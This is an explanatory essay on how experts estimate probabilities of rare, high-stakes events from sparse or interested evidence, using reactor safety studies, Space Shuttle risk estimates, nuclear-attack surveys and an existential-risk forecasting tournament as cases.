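# Expert probability estimates for rare, high-stakes events when the evidence is weak or comes from interested parties

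## What does a probability for a rare catastrophe mean, and why is it hard to check?

Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" both firms already have Chinese spies inside them, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. Readers who cannot verify the claim have to decide how much to trust the number. Governments, insurers and safety engineers face a similar problem when a disaster is so rare that there are too few past cases to estimate its probability. They ask experts for an estimate instead, but the experts often have little evidence beyond doubtful reports and claims from people with something to gain.

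A spy in an AI company could copy its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Nobody can undo the theft, because the thief can easily duplicate the file and the developer can never confirm that every copy is gone. Decisions about how to protect the weights therefore have to come before a theft and rely on an estimate of how likely one is.

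### Probability as a degree of belief

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe two notions of probability. A frequentist probability is a regularity that appears when an experiment is run many times. A Bayesian, or subjective, probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes an event will happen or has happened. Coxon's 90% can only be subjective, because the spies are either there or not, and there is no series of repeated trials in which they turn up nine times out of ten.

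A subjective probability still has to meet some standards. Beard and colleagues point out that a person who states one has to give reasons for it, which others can then challenge. The person's probabilities must also obey the laws of probability theory, a requirement that Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) call coherence in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*. For example, the probabilities of outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility must add up to one. Likewise, someone who gives 90% to spies being in both of two companies must give at least 90% to spies being in the first.

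A sensible estimate usually starts from a base rate, which is how often an event has occurred in a chosen set of comparable cases, called the reference class. To estimate the chance of a house fire this year, a homeowner can count fires in all the country's houses, or only in wooden houses with a stove. The narrower class resembles the house more closely but contains fewer fires to count. Base rates are harder to establish for catastrophes. Researchers have taken rates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nuclear wars from the historical record, according to Beard and colleagues, but that record is open to interpretation. Volcanologists, for example, often consider one widely cited rate for supervolcanic eruptions pessimistic. If an event has never happened, the count is zero, which over a short history is compatible with a wide range of true rates.

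### How evidence should move the number

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a new piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not occur. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The rule then reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose water gets into a basement on one day in 100. A sensor sounds on 90% of those days and, because of faults and damp air, on 9% of dry days. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 90 divided by 9, or 10. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of water by 10, from 1:99 to 10:99. That is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%, so the basement is probably still dry even though the alarm is good evidence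 of water.

The probability of a flood after an alarm depends on how often the basement floods as well as on the sensor. If it floods one day in 1,000, the same alarm raises the probability to only 1%, but if it floods one day in ten, the alarm raises it to 53%. This starting probability, called the prior, usually matters less as evidence accumulates. Beard and colleagues note that evidence about catastrophes is sparse, so priors carry disproportionate weight.

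A listener who hears only that someone puts the probability at 90% can't tell whether that person started with a strong prior or saw strong evidence. Someone who started at even odds needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 to reach 90%, while someone who started at 1% needs a ratio of 891. The listener should therefore ask for both the prior and the evidence.

### Three defects of evidence

Evidence is uncertain when the observation itself may be wrong. Suppose a neighbour looks across the street at dusk and thinks a garage door is open. People misjudge such things at dusk, so the neighbour might report an open door even if it was shut, and the report's likelihood ratio falls towards 1. The owner can at least guess how often the neighbour makes such mistakes, and can go and check the door.

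An unsourced claim is one whose origin the reader cannot identify or check. For example, a message in a parents' group says that the school will close on Friday, but nobody knows who wrote it. It may have come from the head teacher or from a bored pupil, so a parent has little basis for estimating either part of the likelihood ratio (how likely the message would be if the school were going to close, and how likely if it were not). Five parents who forward the message may all be repeating one report.

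An interested source is a person or body that gains if its claim is believed, whether or not the claim is true. For example, a roofer might knock on a homeowner's door and say that the roof will not survive the winter. He may have looked carefully and may be right. But if he would be just as likely to say this about a sound roof, his statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the homeowner's estimate.

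These defects can occur together, as when the roofer passes on what an unnamed colleague thinks he saw from a ladder. It still helps to distinguish them, because looking again can settle an uncertain observation but doesn't change the source's motive.

### Calibration and scores

When a person has stated many probabilities and the outcomes are known, others can test those probabilities. The basic test is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. In an example from Wright and colleagues, it should have rained on 70% of the days when a weather forecaster put the chance of rain at 0.7.

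Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, describe an expert who failed a calibration test. In an earlier study of the danger that space debris poses to crewed flights, he estimated how many radar-tracked objects went into orbit in each of 26 years. For each year he gave a range that he said had a 90% chance of containing the true figure. His ranges missed the true figure 18 times, when a calibrated expert's would have missed it two or three times. The finding is clear because the analysts could compare his ranges with 26 true figures.

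Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but does not help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Forecasters therefore also receive scores that reward telling wet days from dry ones.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With the sign reversed so that lower is again better, the same forecast scores 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it does not, in units called nats.

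Both scores are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, warns that organisers can remove this incentive without noticing. If only the winner of a tournament gets a prize, a contestant in third place near the end can improve his chance of winning by stating more extreme probabilities than he believes.

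### Why rare events defeat the ordinary check

If an expert is right that a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the probability of *n* independent years without one is 0.99 to the power *n*. Statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis when it gave the data a chance of 5% or less. Since 0.99 to the power 299 is about 0.05, a critic who thinks the expert's estimate is too high needs 299 years without a disaster to reject it. Rejecting an estimate of 0.1% a year takes nearly 3,000 years. Ten years without a disaster, which is as much experience as a new technology is likely to have, rule out only rates above about 26% a year.

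Observing many sites at once shortens the time needed to check an estimate: thirty power plants provide 300 plant-years of data in a decade. This works only if the plants are comparable and their failures are independent, so the choice of reference class is again open to dispute.

Bayes' rule similarly shows that a single disaster provides far more evidence about the underlying rate than many years without one. Someone who finds annual rates of 1% and 0.1% equally believable should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 48% after ten years without a disaster, but raise it to about 91% if a disaster happens in the first year.

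Scores do not remove the difficulty, and the Brier score can hide it. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the error adds (*q* − *p*)² to the expected Brier score, and the square of a small number is very small. On the logarithmic score the expected cost of the error is *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). For an event with a true probability of 0.1%, the costs come out as follows:

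| Forecast | Added Brier score | Added logarithmic penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | infinite |
| 0.1% (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25% | 0.000002 | 0.0006 |
| 1% | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |
| 10% | 0.0098 | 0.10 |

If a disaster's true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% is ten times too high but worsens the expected Brier score by only about 0.00008. The error can still matter a great deal to whoever pays for protection. If the disaster would do $10 billion of damage, the expected loss is $10 million at the true probability and $100 million at the forecast one.

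The first and third rows show an example from Jewson (2018), *The problem with the Brier score*. In this example, the Brier score ranks a forecast of 0% above one of 0.25%, even though only the 0% forecast would be proved wrong if the event happened. For this reason, Jewson wants meteorologists to stop using the Brier score, though he admits that his argument rests on intuition about which forecast is better. The correct probability still gets the best expected Brier score, but the score does not account for the ratio between small probabilities, which is most of what a decision-maker needs to know about rare catastrophes.

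Scoring forecasts of rare and common events together makes skill at predicting the rare ones even harder to check. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) object that Brier scores put too much emphasis on questions with a high base rate. The arithmetic supports this. Forecasting 60% instead of 50% for a fair coin toss worsens the expected score by 0.01, as much as about 120 forecasts of 1% for events whose true probability is 0.1%. A forecaster could therefore be very bad at predicting disasters and still rank first by predicting elections and football well.

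Several people have proposed scores that are more sensitive to errors in small probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which concerns outputs that an AI model rarely produces, weights errors by (*t* + ε) to the power −α, where *t* is the probability and α and ε are positive constants. The weight grows as the probability shrinks, and ε keeps it finite at zero. MacKay describes a payment scheme for an earthquake forecaster. She receives one unit minus her stated probability every time, and if an earthquake comes she also loses the amount by which the logarithm of that probability falls below zero. Raising her forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers her pay by almost a tenth each time no earthquake comes, but it cuts her additional loss in an earthquake from 13.8 units to 2.3. The scheme penalizes forecasts that are too high as well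 as those that are too low, and it remains proper.

Choosing among such scores is partly a matter of judgement, because different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data (*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, 2025). With limited data, the worse forecaster can also score better by luck. In MacKay's example, a forecaster says 60% when the true probability is 50%, while an imaginary rival always gives the true probability. Over 100 questions, the first forecaster still has a 16% chance of beating the rival, and over 400 he has a 2% chance. Scores swing more sharply for rare events. Under the logarithmic score, each time the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who correctly says 0.1% gains about 0.009 nats on a rival who says 1%. When it does happen, she loses 2.3 nats to the rival, which wipes out the gains from about 250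 questions where it didn't.

Even a long record without a catastrophe may mislead, because acting on a prediction can change the outcome. A warning that leads to good precautions will look like a false alarm afterward. Wright and colleagues give the example of a waiter who decides that certain customers look mean, serves them badly, gets no tip and concludes that he was right. The historical record also cannot include a catastrophe that would have left nobody alive to study it, however probable it was. Beard and colleagues call this the "anthropic shadow".

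Wright and colleagues conclude that when there are no past outcomes to compare judgements with, an analyst can check the judgements only for coherence. Coherent judgements can still be wrong, and they compare a coherent judge to a metre rule that is really 99 centimetres long, which gives the same wrong answer every time. An analyst can also test the expert on seed questions, whose answers are known to the organisers but not to the expert. These tests measure skill on the questions asked, but they don't show whether that skill carries over to estimating the probability of the catastrophe.

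## How accurate have experts been about rare disasters?

One way to judge experts on rare disasters is to check their past estimates against what happened. Nuclear reactors and Space Shuttles have run long enough to compare those estimates with the number of accidents. The test is weaker for nuclear attack and human extinction. There has been no nuclear attack since 1945 and human extinction has never happened, so experts can only be checked on related questions that already have answers.

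### Core melts in nuclear reactors

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked experts how likely a reactor accident was in which the cooling, the emergency cooling and the containment building all fail. The commission put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. It admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

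In 1972 the AEC began a much larger study, which its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years at a cost of about $4 million. They set out to estimate the probability of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, because only a core melt can release large amounts of radioactivity. American plants had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without one. By the usual 5% standard, that record could rule out only rates above about one per 67 reactor-years.

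Rasmussen's team estimated how often pumps, valves and operators fail, and used fault trees to work out how such failures combine. The team estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, and thought its accident probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of about five. In the summary, it judged that with 100 reactors running, an accident that killed 1,000 people was as likely as a meteor strike that killed as many.

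The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which sponsored the study, had a stake in a low risk estimate. It had told Congress that the study would inform its advice on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what nuclear operators must pay after an accident. Joseph Hendrie (1979), chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), later recounted this in a statement to Congress. Some AEC officials also hoped to use the method to prove that reactors were safe, according to an NRC history.

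After complaints from Congress, the commission asked seven outside reviewers with a wide range of views on nuclear safety to examine the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had not accounted for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which raised the estimate. It had also dealt inadequately with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once, and this lowered the estimate. The reviewers could not tell which error was larger, or therefore whether one in 20,000 was too high or too low. They were certain that the error ranges were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

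One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a core-melt probability well below the upper limit set by experience. Rasmussen's estimate was about 1/300 of that limit.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, a reply that drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, took a more favourable view of the number. It judged that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and at worst four times too low, but that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Critics and defenders disagreed about the direction of the error, but both thought the team had been too sure of its answer.

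In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it no longer considered the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of overall risk reliable. Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. American plants had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. The chance of at least one melt in that time was about 2% if melts occurred once per 20,000 reactor-years, and under 0.2% if the true rate was 12 times lower.

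That seems to count against the estimate, but the later American record fits it better. The United States has since run about a hundred reactors for more than four decades without another core melt, so the overall rate is very roughly one melt in 4,500 reactor-years. If the estimate of one in 20,000 were right, there would be about a 20% chance of at least one melt over that span, so one melt is consistent with it. The observed rate is close to one in 4,000, the pessimistic end of the team's own range. The count includes plants that their owners modified after the accident, so it doesn't measure the 1975 reactors alone.

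Accidents abroad showed more clearly what the study had missed. It did not cover the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. But the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 were boiling-water reactors, one of the two types it did cover. If meltdowns were independent and each reactor had a yearly probability of one in 20,000, three particular reactors would all melt down in the same year once every 8 trillion years on average. At Fukushima, one earthquake and the tsunami that followed cut the power to all three. Lewis and colleagues had objected in 1978 to the study's treatment of common-cause failures and to its conclusion that earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

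Analysts had found other gaps before Fukushima. In a later study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed kinds of failure that experts had recognised less well in 1975, including leaking seals on coolant pumps and hidden dependencies between systems. It advised caution about any core-damage estimate below one in 100,000 per reactor-year.

Rasmussen's team did better at identifying how a core melt might happen. It had concluded that small leaks of coolant, human error and "transients" (events that force a reactor to shut down) contributed substantially to the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained that the regulator's priorities did not reflect this finding. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a transient. A valve then stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they misread the situation.

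### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, and its crew of seven died. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ran from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and NASA managers the lower ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

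The best evidence was the record of earlier rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. That count included new designs with faults that engineers later fixed, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature rockets. He thought careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk.

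NASA officials rejected earlier rockets as a reference class for the Space Shuttle because those rockets carried no people. In a 1985 safety analysis for Shuttle missions with a plutonium power supply, they wrote that since the Shuttle carried a crew, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Richard Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

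The estimates for the main engines alone varied just as widely:

| Who estimated | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The estimates fall as the estimator's stake in the engine's reputation rises, though four estimates are too few to prove a pattern. Technical knowledge does not explain this order, since the manufacturer's engineers presumably knew the engine as well as anyone. Feynman made his own rough calculation from test data. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, with only three of those failures in the second half. If the next 250,000 seconds brought just one unexpected failure, the chance of such a failure would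 be about 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

NASA managers depended on government money and had promised a busy flight schedule, and admitting a high probability of disaster would have put both at risk. Feynman suggested that they may have given a low estimate to reassure the government and keep its funding, or that they sincerely believed the estimate, which would mean they hardly communicated with their own engineers. The estimate was equally wrong in either case, and an outsider can't easily tell which explanation is right.

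Managers also drew the wrong lesson from successful flights. On several of them, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the solid rockets. In one case the gas had eroded a third of a ring's radius, and officials described this as a safety factor of three because a ring failed in tests only when cut to a depth of a full radius. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. He compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next will be safe. These flights were near misses and should have raised the estimated probability of an accident.

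The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011. NASA lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and then *Columbia* in 2003, or about one in every 68 flights. If the risk per flight were 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of losing at least two would be 39%. If it were 1 in 100,000, the chance would be less than one in a million. Exactly two losses are about 260,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure, which would outweigh almost any prior.

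This comparison somewhat favors the engineers, because Feynman collected their estimates after the *Challenger* accident. A fairer test uses only the 110 later flights, one of which ended in the loss of the shuttle. The engineers' figure implies a 67% chance of at least one loss in those flights, while management's implies 0.1%. Management's estimate still fits the record poorly, even though NASA had redesigned the rocket joints before those flights.

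### A nuclear attack within ten years

In late 2004 and early 2005, Senator Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts, and 85 answered. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports that the median estimate of the probability of an attack with a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world in the next ten years was 20%, and the average was 29.2%.

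The respondents disagreed widely. Their median estimate over five years was 10%, but nine of the 82 who answered gave 50% or more, and six gave zero or close to it. The average was well above the median for both the five-year and ten-year answers because a minority gave very high figures. Unlike the engineers who counted rocket failures, these experts had no series of comparable events, so they relied on what they knew about terrorist groups, black markets and poorly guarded weapons.

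Lugar chose experts whose opinions he valued, and he did not present the result as a scientific poll. He and Senator Sam Nunn, one of the respondents, had founded the American programme to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. Almost four-fifths of the respondents thought their country spent too little on preventing the spread of such weapons, and none thought it spent too much. Many of them worked in a field that gains money and attention when the risk looks high. But their views on spending don't show that anyone exaggerated, since people who sincerely think a risk is high will also want to spend more on it.

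No nuclear attack happened in the following ten years, but this is only weak evidence against the higher estimates, because an expert who said 20% also gave an 80% chance of no attack. Suppose a reader in 2005 had found 20% and 2% per decade equally believable. After ten years without an attack, the reader's probability that 20% was the right figure would have fallen only from 50% to 45%. The 85 experts were all forecasting the same event, so its outcome is only one test of their accuracy.

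More extreme forecasts are easier to reject. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the probability of a nuclear explosion in the following year at 20%, though he added that it could be 10%. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear weapons, pointed out that 20% a year compounds to almost 90% over ten years, which would leave only an 11% chance of a decade without an explosion. The blogger would have put the annual probability about ten times lower, at about 2%, which compounds to 18% over a decade, close to Lugar's median.

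Lugar also asked how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and the outcome is clearer for that question. No country besides North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006, is known to have acquired them in the twenty years after the survey. For the first five years, 65 of 83 respondents predicted one or two new nuclear states, so most were right if they did not already count North Korea as a nuclear power. Most predicted too many for the longer periods. For ten years, 60 of 77 expected between two and five, and only eight expected fewer than two. For twenty years, 46 of 63 expected between four and ten, and only three expected fewer than two.

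The forecasts therefore became much too pessimistic as the horizon lengthened. One respondent called the findings pessimistic in a later post on the same blog, *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009). The group overestimated the spread of weapons but may not have overestimated the risk of an attack, since a terrorist could steal a bomb from an existing arsenal. Their error is still a reason to lower the 20% somewhat, because new nuclear states were one of the routes to an attack that worried them.

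### Human extinction by 2100

The largest attempt to collect and compare probability estimates for rare disasters was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons, biology or climate. Others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. They wrote out their reasons for others to read. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive reasons and for predicting what other participants would forecast, because the outcomes of forecasts for 2100 would not be known for decades.

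The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters.

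In percentage points, specialists and superforecasters differed most about AI and least about nuclear war, but the ratios between their estimates were similar for these two dangers. The specialists' probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war (0.55% against 0.074%). Participants who gave high figures for one danger also tended to give high figures for the others. Both patterns suggest that a general outlook on catastrophe explains part of the disagreement, in addition to anything the specialists knew about their own subjects.

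Differences in who joined and who stayed may have widened the gap. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. A commenter on the institute's announcement also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Another commenter countered that some forecasters with very strong recent records give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but conceded that he had only a handful of examples.

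Neither group changed its estimates much after four months of paid argument. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 8 would have moved a superforecaster from 0.38% to the specialists' 3%, so the superforecasters must have found the specialists' arguments much weaker than that. Some participants blamed waits of more than a week for replies, and others blamed hasty written notes or excessive team loyalty.

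Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation. They think people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more when no result will soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, and made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. However, someone who expects AI to be safe for a decade and dangerous later would also give extreme forecasts only for the distant future.

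By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* found that superforecasters and specialists in their own fields had been almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than extending current trends.

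Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The following table shows the probability each group had given to the results language models achieved on three tests, and to an AI system performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
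| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On climate technology, both groups instead overestimated progress, and the specialists did worse. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The specialists were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Perhaps they expected fast progress in every technology they studied, which was right for AI but not for climate technology.

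Specialists' better forecasts of AI's progress are only weak evidence that they are also right about extinction. If the four AI outcomes were independent, the specialists' higher probabilities would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 in their favour. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in AI models, so together they count as little more than one surprise, with a ratio somewhere between 2 and 4. The outcomes also concern how fast AI improves, and a person can expect very capable AI soon and still think it unlikely to kill everyone, because extinction requires several further steps that no resolved question covers.

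The institute compared each participant's short-range accuracy with their long-range estimates of risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. This doesn't prove that short-range skill is irrelevant. Thirty-eight questions measure an individual's skill imprecisely, which makes any real correlation look smaller. Anyone who expected nothing unusual to happen would also have done well on many of the questions, so those questions are a poor test of the ability to foresee a catastrophe. Even so, nobody can currently use this record to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

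### When expert judgement is valid

Research on other professions helps explain why some of these estimates were much better than others. Two members of Wright's team reviewed earlier studies and found that experts performed well in six and poorly in nine. Experts did well when the task matched their daily work and they could learn from prompt, clear results. If either condition was missing, they tended to do no better than novices.

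Weather forecasters meet both conditions. They have plenty of data, state probabilities every day and soon see the outcome. For some kinds of weather, their judgement has been more accurate than the statistical methods available at the time. But experience is not enough without attention to results. Blackjack dealers who watched thousands of hands a week judged the frequency of certain hands no better than other people, apparently because they had no reason to keep track.

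Risk assessors often get no feedback. Wright and colleagues describe a test in which professional life insurance underwriters and students estimated how often various causes of death occur. Both groups ranked the causes fairly well but overestimated the probabilities, and the students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. The underwriters did better only when they judged how many times more common one cause was than another. The reactor study was similarly more accurate about the relative importance of different accidents than about the overall probability.

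Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reach a similar conclusion about industrial accidents. They think an expert's judgement may deserve extra weight when it concerns a local mechanism that the expert understands well, such as whether a structure will bear a load. A Shuttle engineer who studied cracks in turbine blades had this kind of knowledge. Expert judgement deserves less weight when experts have few past cases and a poor understanding of the causes, as was true of Lugar's respondents and is true of anyone who estimates the chance of human extinction by 2100.

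Seniority is a poor guide to how accurate an expert's estimates are. NASA's managers outranked its engineers, but their estimate of the probability of losing a Space Shuttle was about a thousand times lower, even though they had the failure record of earlier rockets. Wright and colleagues found that insurers graded trainee underwriters by how closely their judgements matched those of senior colleagues. A customer whom an underwriter wrongly accepts may not die until 20 years into the policy, so an underwriter can become senior before anyone knows whether their judgements were right.

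## How much does the answer depend on how the question is asked?

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the probability of human extinction as a percentage. When the organisers asked members of the public the same questions in another form, the typical answer fell by a factor of more than half a million. People's estimates of very small probabilities seem to depend partly on how the question is asked.

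### Percentages against odds

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates as a comparison group. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the specialists.

The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again. This time it showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

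| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The lower answers are not obviously better. At a constant rate, a risk of 1 in 15 million over 78 years implies one extinction about every 1.2 billion years, whereas a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. The new form of the question may have replaced overestimates with underestimates. AI's share of the total risk changed little, though, at 40% in one form and 50% in the other.

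Nobody can tell from this experiment what caused the drop, because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time. Readers of its announcement disagreed about which mattered more. One blamed the format, arguing that people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99 and see odds used for lotteries, so someone who thinks extinction "possible, but extremely unlikely" may write 1% on one form and one in a million on the other. Another reader suspected the examples, since many of them had tiny probabilities, and proposed a test in which one group would see those probabilities written as percentages (0.0003% for lightning), and another would answer in odds but see only fairly common events, the rarest being 1 in 100.

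The institute later ran a partial test, which its research director, Ezra Karger, described in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). It removed the lowest examples from the list and asked again. Several respondents chose the lowest probability still listed. So the examples partly determine some people's answers, but the format may matter too. Respondents who are asked the same question again may also infer that their first answer was wrong.

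Karger could not say whether these respondents have a poor grasp of small numbers or only meant "very low". He gave an example that fits either explanation, in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, about extinction from AI. She called herself an optimist and then put the chance at about 15%.

The obvious next step is to give specialists and superforecasters both forms of the question, but as of September 2024 the institute had not done so, according to Karger. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most specialists had already thought about their views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader who blamed the format agreed, but replied that with a gap of six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million), a much smaller effect could still matter. Even a hundredfold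 drop would reduce the specialists' 3% estimate for AI extinction to 0.03%, far below the superforecasters' estimate.

### Neglect and inflation near zero

People usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but once someone asks them to think about it, they give it too much weight. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, calls this a "Heisenberg effect", after the physical principle that measuring a particle disturbs it.

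Kahneman and Tversky (1979) found that people choosing between gambles overweighted a described chance of 1 in 1,000, whether of a gain or a loss. Of their respondents, 72% preferred a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning 5,000 to a certain 5, though the two are worth the same on average. When the sums were losses, 83% preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Training offers limited protection, since professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology also overvalued small chances in an earlier experiment by Preston and Baratta (1948).

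People neglect rare outcomes when they learn from experience and nobody states the odds. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) offered a choice between a certain $3 and an 80% chance of $4. Of those who read a description of the gamble, 36% took it, compared with 88% of those who learned about it by pressing buttons and watching the payouts. Many of the second group had pressed only a few times and had rarely or never seen the gamble pay nothing. The effect should be much stronger for a one-in-a-thousand disaster, since most people have never seen one.

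These experiments measured choices, and people can choose as if a risk were large without stating a high probability for it. Still, the results suggest why surveys and institutions can err in opposite directions. A survey about extinction may raise people's estimates by making them picture something they otherwise ignore. A company that has never had a break-in or asked anyone about one may budget as if the probability were zero.

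Some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters cannot tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a regulator should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris's post, thought that many people who believe a risk is one in 100 million would write 0.001%, because they rarely think about probabilities that small, and that few would make the reverse mistake. If he is right, the rule corrects for an error that seldom happens. His claim is a guess about psychology, but the institute could test it with risks whose size is known.

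### Named causes and equal shares

Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. In their support theory, each description *A* has a degree of support *s*(*A*), which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is:

*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

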